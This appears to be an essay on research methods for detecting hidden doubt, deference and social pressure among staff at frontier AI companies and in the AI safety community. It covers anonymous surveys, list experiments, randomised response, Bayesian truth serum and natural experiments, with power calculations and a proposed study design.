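Researchers who plan ahead can test for conformity better than those who search sign-up lists and leaked messages after the event. They need to find out whether people say something different in private, and why people agree. These questions require different methods, because someone who has sincerely adopted her chief executive's opinion will repeat it even in an anonymous survey.

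In the examples below, 55% of staff at an imaginary company doubt the safety plan, but only 40% say so when colleagues or managers might see their answers.

### Anonymous and named answers

The simplest method is to divide staff at random into two groups. One group answers anonymously, while the other knows that colleagues will see their names. Large random groups should contain nearly the same share of doubters, so a clear difference in their answers must come from whether the answers were named. With about 170 people in each group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point gap, a probability known as the study's power. *How big a sample do I need?* explains that a study with too few people can easily miss a real effect.

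A gap between the groups can appear without anyone lying, because some doubters may decline to answer. Suppose the named group has 100 people, 55 of them doubters. If 25 doubters decline and everyone else answers honestly, 30 of the 75 who answer will express doubt, which is 40% rather than 55%. Researchers should therefore count refusals in both groups.

Comparing a named survey with an anonymous one works only if people believe the promise of anonymity. In a small firm they may have good reason to doubt it, since only one employee may match a given team, job level and year of joining, and her manager may recognise her phrasing in a written comment. If people who doubt the promise are as careful in the anonymous survey as in the named one, the results will look the same as those from a company where people speak freely. An outside organisation should run the survey, ask for few personal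 details and publish no figures for groups of fewer than about 20 people.

Off-the-record interviews can also draw out private views. Qureshi describes long interviews of this kind with researchers at frontier AI companies. Almost none of the researchers knew what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, whatever they thought about AI. But unless the same people also answer on the record, nobody can tell how much speaking off the record changed their answers.

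### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without requiring anyone to state it directly. The researcher gives a random half of the staff four harmless statements, such as "I work from home at least one day a week" and "I changed teams in the past year". The other half get the same four plus "I doubt that our safety plan would work". Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.55, about 55% of staff doubt the plan.

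*The association between Marital Locus of Control and break-up intentions* (2023) describes a list experiment on whether people had thought of leaving their partners, and traces the technique to Miller in 1984. The technique relies on three assumptions: people are assigned to groups at random, adding the sensitive statement does not change how they count the others, and they count the sensitive statement honestly.

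Someone who reports that all five statements on the list are true of her has admitted her doubts. *Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) tries to fix this weakness with a different kind of count. In a small firm, a lower number can also give her away, because her manager may know which harmless statements are true of her, such as that she works from home or has changed teams. The harmless statements should therefore be ones that a manager can't check and that are rarely all true of the same person.

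A worried doubter can also leave the sensitive statement out of her count. If 15 of every 55 doubters did this, the list would give 40%, the same as the direct question, and the company would seem to have no hidden doubt. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) proposes a way to estimate how often people misreport. The method needs at least three harmless questions.

The greater problem for most companies is sample size. Suppose each group has 400 people and the variance of the counts is 1. The standard error of the list estimate, a measure of how far chance typically moves it, is √(1/400 + 1/400), or 7.1 percentage points. The researcher also directly asks the 400 people with the shorter list the question, and their 40% figure has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/400), or 2.4 points. The standard error of the gap between the two estimates is therefore √(7.1² + 2.4²),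 or about 7.5 points. The 15-point gap is only about twice that, so the study has roughly an even chance of detecting it.

For 80% power, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (1 + 1 + 0.24) × (2.8 ÷ 0.15)² ≈ 780.

When OpenAI's staff wrote their letter in 2023, the whole company had 770 employees, too few to fill even one of the two groups.

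Real gaps may well be smaller than 15 points. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, pooled 30 years of list experiments and found that misreporting typically shifted the results by less than 10 points. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about 1,760 people per group. Blair and colleagues advise weighing the bias of a direct question against the imprecision of an indirect one. They also recommend asking whom respondents are worried about, whether respondents think that person can learn their answers, which answer that person would prefer, and what would happen to respondents who gave a different one. An employee may fear her manager's reaction on one question and her AI safety friends' reaction on another, and the manager and friends may want opposite answers.

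Researchers can get a more precise estimate from the same sample by also asking everyone directly. *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013) describes a similar approach. If nobody falsely claims to be a doubter, the 40% who admit doubts can be counted as doubters, and the list is needed only for the other 60%. A quarter of those are hiding their doubts. With 240 people who don't admit doubts in each group, the standard error is 9.1 points, so the 25% is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, each group would need about 420 people in total instead of 780. However, asking a frightened employee directly may make her more careful when she answers the list question.

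### Randomised response

In randomised response, chance gives people an excuse for their answers. Each employee privately rolls a die. She says "yes, I doubt the plan" if it shows 1, says "no" if it shows 6, and tells the truth otherwise. If p is the true share of doubters, the expected share of yes answers is

1/6 + (2/3)p.

When 53.3% say yes, p is 55%. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the first version of this method in 1965.

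The method assumes that people follow the die, even when the roll requires a loyal employee to claim doubts she doesn't have. If a fifth of staff said no whatever they rolled, the estimate would fall from 55% to 39%, hiding the gap completely. The method also protects doubters less than it seems to, because they say yes five times in six and everyone else does so one time in six. If a manager thought an employee was 55% likely to be a doubter and learned that she said yes, he should raise that to 86%. In a small firm, employees should use their own dice, because they may suspect that an online one records their rolls.

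All these methods trade some precision for protection. The following group sizes would give an 80% chance of detecting the 15-point gap:

| Method | People per group |
|---|---|
| Anonymous against named answers | 170 |
| Randomised response against direct answers | 280 |
| List experiment, with everyone also asked directly | 420 |
| List experiment against direct answers | 780 |

For a company of a few hundred people, a well-run anonymous survey is usually the best choice. Randomized response and list experiments, which are designed to hide each person's answer even from the researchers, are worth the extra effort only if employees would trust them but wouldn't trust a promise of anonymity.

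### Bayesian truth serum

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed in 2004, rewards people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. She earns points for accurate predictions, and for her own answer she earns

ln(actual share giving that answer ÷ average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted therefore score well.

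People can expect to score best by answering honestly because they tend to treat their own view as a sign of what others think. Suppose doubters predict that 50% of staff doubt the plan, and supporters predict 30%. If 55% actually doubt it, the average prediction is about 40%. An honest doubter then earns ln(0.55 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.3 points, and an honest supporter loses about 0.3. The supporter should still have answered honestly, because she had expected her view to be more common than the average prediction.

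This reasoning fails if doubters think they are nearly alone while supporters, having heard complaints, guess that doubt is common. The 2022 survey of language researchers showed how badly colleagues can misjudge one another. In a team of ten, one answer also moves the actual share by ten percentage points, so scores depend heavily on chance.

The rewards are a larger problem at an AI company. Somebody has to connect answers with names to pay them, and a $50 bonus won't persuade an employee to answer honestly if they fear losing shares worth millions. The method is better suited to people who would answer carelessly than to people who are afraid. Even without payment, the predictions are useful because they show whether doubters know how many colleagues agree with them.

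### Checking a survey's sample

Few surveys of AI workers use any of these methods. In October 2026, Mousicos reported on a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% feared losing equity. The figures seem to confirm that people in AI are afraid to speak, but their value as evidence depends on who ran the survey, who answered and how Movchan found the respondents.

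Movchan published the results on its own blog. An agency can benefit from the attention a striking number brings, so it is worth checking the full questionnaire and the results that didn't make the headline. The headline was about safety, but the question covered "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the 82% could include an engineer who kept quiet when her boss exaggerated a chatbot's accuracy.

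To apply the result to OpenAI or Anthropic, a reader would need to know how many of these "AI workers" were employed at such companies and what jobs they did.

Recruitment matters because people with a grievance may be keener to answer. Even if only half of AI workers had ever stayed quiet, 82% of respondents could report having done so if that half were about 4.6 times as likely to respond as the rest. The 82% should also be compared with results from other industries. Many people in any industry have at some point kept a concern to themselves in a meeting, so nurses or bank staff might answer the same question similarly.

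Another recent survey shows which details are useful. The Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, from Playtech.ro, says that Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026 who had published or contributed to AI research. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced development. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

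SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research conducted with current and former AI company staff. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts and acknowledges that the sample is unrepresentative, with too many people from safety teams. It had recorded 22 interviews and released 12, only one of them with someone who had worked at Anthropic. The report also covers a December 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which 1,489 researchers estimated the risk of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The average estimate was 18% and the median was 10%, but only about a tenth of those invited responded.

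A question's format can also change how common a concern appears. Karanam analysed 3,718 concerns that researchers described in their own words, and the most common, malicious use, made up only 10.6%. People mention any particular concern less often when they have to think of it themselves than when they only have to say yes to it.

### Before and after a leader speaks

To find out why staff agree, researchers can ask for their opinions, both anonymously and by name, shortly before and after the chief executive announces his. If he gives no new facts or arguments and their anonymous answers move towards his, this suggests that they are deferring to him rather than responding to the same evidence. If only their named answers move, social pressure is more likely.

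Comparing opinion before and after a leader speaks can be misleading, because leaders often speak in response to something that has just happened. Before Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* had quoted several worried researchers, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who called the pace "frankly terrifying". Someone comparing polls from 1 and 20 September might have credited Amodei with a change that was already under way before he wrote.

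To measure how much a chief executive's talk changes employees' opinions, a company could show a recording to a random half of staff on Monday and the rest on Friday, and survey everyone on Wednesday. Both groups would have seen the same news, so any difference between them should come from the talk. If the Monday group told the others what the chief executive had said, the survey would underestimate his influence. The company could also give some employees only his conclusion and others his reasons too. If employees change their minds only when given the reasons, the reasons may have persuaded them.

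### Hiding the author's name

The ICML trial randomised who was asked to speak first, but an experiment can also randomise whether readers learn who made a claim. Staff might read a short forecast and say whether they agree, with a random half told that it came from the chief executive and the rest shown no name. Because both groups read the same text, the evidence in it cannot explain a difference in agreement.

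Combining this with anonymous and named answers can separate deference from social pressure. These figures are invented:

| | Author hidden | Chief executive named | Effect of his name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous answers | 40% agree | 50% agree | +10 points |
| Named answers | 42% agree | 62% agree | +20 points |

The 10-point effect in anonymous answers looks like deference, and the extra 10 points in named answers look like pressure to conform. Detecting that extra effect with 80% power would take roughly 3,100 people if each read one forecast. About 400 people could be enough if each read eight forecasts and agreeing with one forecast did not make a person more likely to agree with another.

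The experiment works only if readers can't guess the missing name. Employees of Anthropic would recognise many of Amodei's opinions, so the researcher should pick less familiar claims and ask readers afterwards who they thought had made them. She should also use forecasts that the leader really made, since inventing them would make staff distrust later surveys. If staff agree more with a claim when the leader's name is attached, they aren't necessarily being irrational, since deference can be reasonable.

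### Changing jobs and selling shares

Researchers can test whether pay affects beliefs by anonymously surveying the same employees over time. Employees' shares usually vest in stages over several years, on dates fixed long in advance. The day after a vesting date, an employee has the same colleagues, boss and access to evidence as the day before it. If her view of the company's risks changes then, money is a more likely explanation than any of the other four.

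Vesting may not change an employee's incentives much, because she still owns shares that could lose value. The date when she can first sell them may be more useful to study. Employees of newly listed companies often have to wait several months to sell. If Anthropic's staff face such a restriction after the company's share sale in November 2026, it would be useful to survey them when the restriction ends. Researchers should compare people by when they could sell rather than by whether they did, because those who sell may already have become pessimistic about the company.

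Changing employer is a less precise test, though comparing different moves can help. Someone who leaves for a rival AI company changes colleagues but keeps well-paid work and access to unpublished results, whereas someone who leaves for a university may lose the pay and access too. If only those who go to universities change their views, social pressure from former colleagues probably didn't cause their earlier views, but pay or access to unpublished results may have.

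People also choose when to leave, often because of what they believe. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 and, according to Common Dreams, said in September that many researchers "believe they are building something that could kill everyone". He added that his job had been to think about how to stop it, so he was evidently worried before he left. Someone who questioned him only after he left might mistake his new freedom to speak for a change of mind.

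### New hires and long-serving staff

Selection is easiest to see before a new employee starts work. Researchers can survey people after they accept a job but before their first day, and ask the same questions of candidates who turned down an offer or were rejected. If new hires already agree with the leaders much more than the other candidates do, selection explains at least part of the staff's agreement. If their views start out similar to the other candidates' and move towards the leaders' over the next two years, deference, pressure, pay or evidence must have changed them.

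Comparing this year's recruits with long-serving staff at a single point in time can make it look as if people changed their minds when those who disagreed had left. Suppose a company hires 100 people, 50 of whom agree with its leaders. Over three years, 30 of those who disagree resign, and nobody changes their mind. Agreement among those who remain rises from 50% to 71%, as it might if the company had persuaded many of the people who disagreed. Researchers therefore have to follow individuals over time, including those who leave.

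Recruits from different years may also have started with different views. Someone who joined in 2021 had never used ChatGPT, and someone who joined in 2026 may have chosen the company after reading about Coxon. New hires may try to please their employer before they start, so their answers need as much protection as anyone else's.

### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers can study what happens when a field loses its leader by treating deaths as natural experiments, events outside their control that work somewhat like randomised trials. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States. Between 1975 and 2003, 452 of them died while still active in research, at a median age of 61. These 452 had published an average of 138 papers each and received an average of about $16.6 million each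 in grants from the National Institutes of Health.

Azoulay and colleagues used software that groups papers by topic to identify the small fields in which each star scientist had worked shortly before dying. They matched these with similar fields whose star was still alive. The matched fields show what would probably have happened without the death. For example, if outsiders' papers rose by 15% in fields that lost a star and by 6% in the matched fields, the death would account for about 9 percentage points of the increase.

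After a star scientist died, former collaborators published less in the field, but other scientists published more. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that papers by non-collaborators increased by 8.6% on average. Many of these non-collaborators were new to the field. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

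The stars' deaths brought no new evidence about biology, so shared evidence is a poor explanation for why newcomers entered their fields. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that living stars had used their power over grants or journals to keep people out. The prospect of challenging a star seems to have been enough to deter outsiders, and most of the newcomers entered after the deaths of especially accomplished scientists. Fewer newcomers arrived where the star's collaborators formed a tight group or controlled access to funding and publication.

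This fits either deference or social pressure. An outsider might stay away because she assumes the star is right or because she expects a hostile reception. The study also measured what people published, and much of the change came from new people entering a field, so it could have happened without anyone changing their mind. The fall in collaborators' papers is even harder to interpret, because they had lost a colleague and perhaps a source of funding. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* cites a 5–8% drop in collaborators' productivity after some stars died unexpectedly.

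The design would be hard to copy in AI. A sudden death is useful because it is unrelated to the state of the field, and 185 of the 452 scientists died suddenly. AI leaders more often resign, change companies or lose their jobs, usually for reasons related to their work. A leader's unexpected illness would be a closer match, but there may never be enough cases. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, and a few companies dominate AI research much more than any institution dominates the life sciences.

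### A study of one company and one safety community

A feasible study could follow 2,000 researchers and engineers at a frontier AI company and 1,000 AI safety researchers who don't work there. The organisers would recruit the safety researchers from a list of safety organisations' staff, recent grant recipients and graduates of training programmes such as MATS, instead of posting an open link on LessWrong. They should not assume that the safety researchers agree with one another, because *Big Picture AI Safety* found more opposition to standard views than its interviewer had expected, and a field more divided than outsiders might infer.

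If 60% of the company's staff and 40% of the safety researchers took part, the study would include 1,200 staff and 400 researchers. If half of each group answered by name and half anonymously, the study would have 80% power to detect a difference between the halves of about 8 percentage points at the company and 14 among the safety researchers. A list experiment would be too imprecise in either group.

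A university team would run the surveys. Participants would make up their own codes so that the team could link their answers over time without holding a list of names. Only those in the named half would identify themselves, and they would know this beforehand. The company would let staff answer during working hours, but it would not see individual anonymous answers or have a veto over publication. A company may grant outsiders considerable access, as Anthropic did when METR spent 11 weeks inside it, but it might be less willing to accept a survey of its own staff's doubts.

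The surveys would run every three months for 18 months, with a short extra round after any major model release or public statement by the company's leaders. New employees would answer before their first day, and people who left would answer again three months later. The safety community has no shared chief executive or company stock, so the researchers would instead study its most respected forecasters and the dates of grant decisions.

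Each survey would ask for:

- the probability of an AI catastrophe by a fixed date
- the year by which AI is as likely as not to have automated AI research
- whether the company's safety plan would work, and whether it should pause alone if its safeguards fell behind
- a guess at colleagues' average answer to each question
- the people or documents that most influenced the respondent

Once during the study, participants would also judge eight real forecasts, with the author's name shown on a random half of them. To test the effect of evidence, 80 safety researchers would sign confidentiality agreements. Forty would read unpublished test results from the company without its leaders' conclusions, and 40 would read public material of the same length. If changes in each researcher's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe had a standard deviation of 15 points, the study could detect a difference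 of about 9 points between the two groups.

The researchers would publish in advance which results would count against each explanation:

| Explanation | At the company | In the safety community |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Safety researchers who read its unpublished results move no closer to its staff's views than those who read public material | New public test results barely change views, even among people who have read them closely |
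| Deference | Leaders' names change anonymous agreement by less than about 4 points | Well-known forecasters change their dates without giving reasons, and anonymous answers stay where they were |
| Social pressure | Named and anonymous answers differ by less than 8 points, with similar refusal rates | The same, with a limit of 14 points |
| Pay and career incentives | Views stay the same when staff can first sell shares, and don't vary with the size of their holdings | Views stay the same after people win or lose grants |
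| Selection | New hires resemble candidates who turned the company down or whom it rejected, and leavers resemble those who stay | New entrants to training programmes resemble rejected applicants, and leavers resemble those who stay |

A result below one of these limits would make a large effect unlikely without ruling out a small one. The test of pay would be the least certain at the company, because everyone there might gain the right to sell shares on the same day. If a new model came out that week, the researchers couldn't tell whether the money or the model had changed people's minds. They would have to check whether employees with many shares had changed their views more than colleagues in similar jobs who had few.
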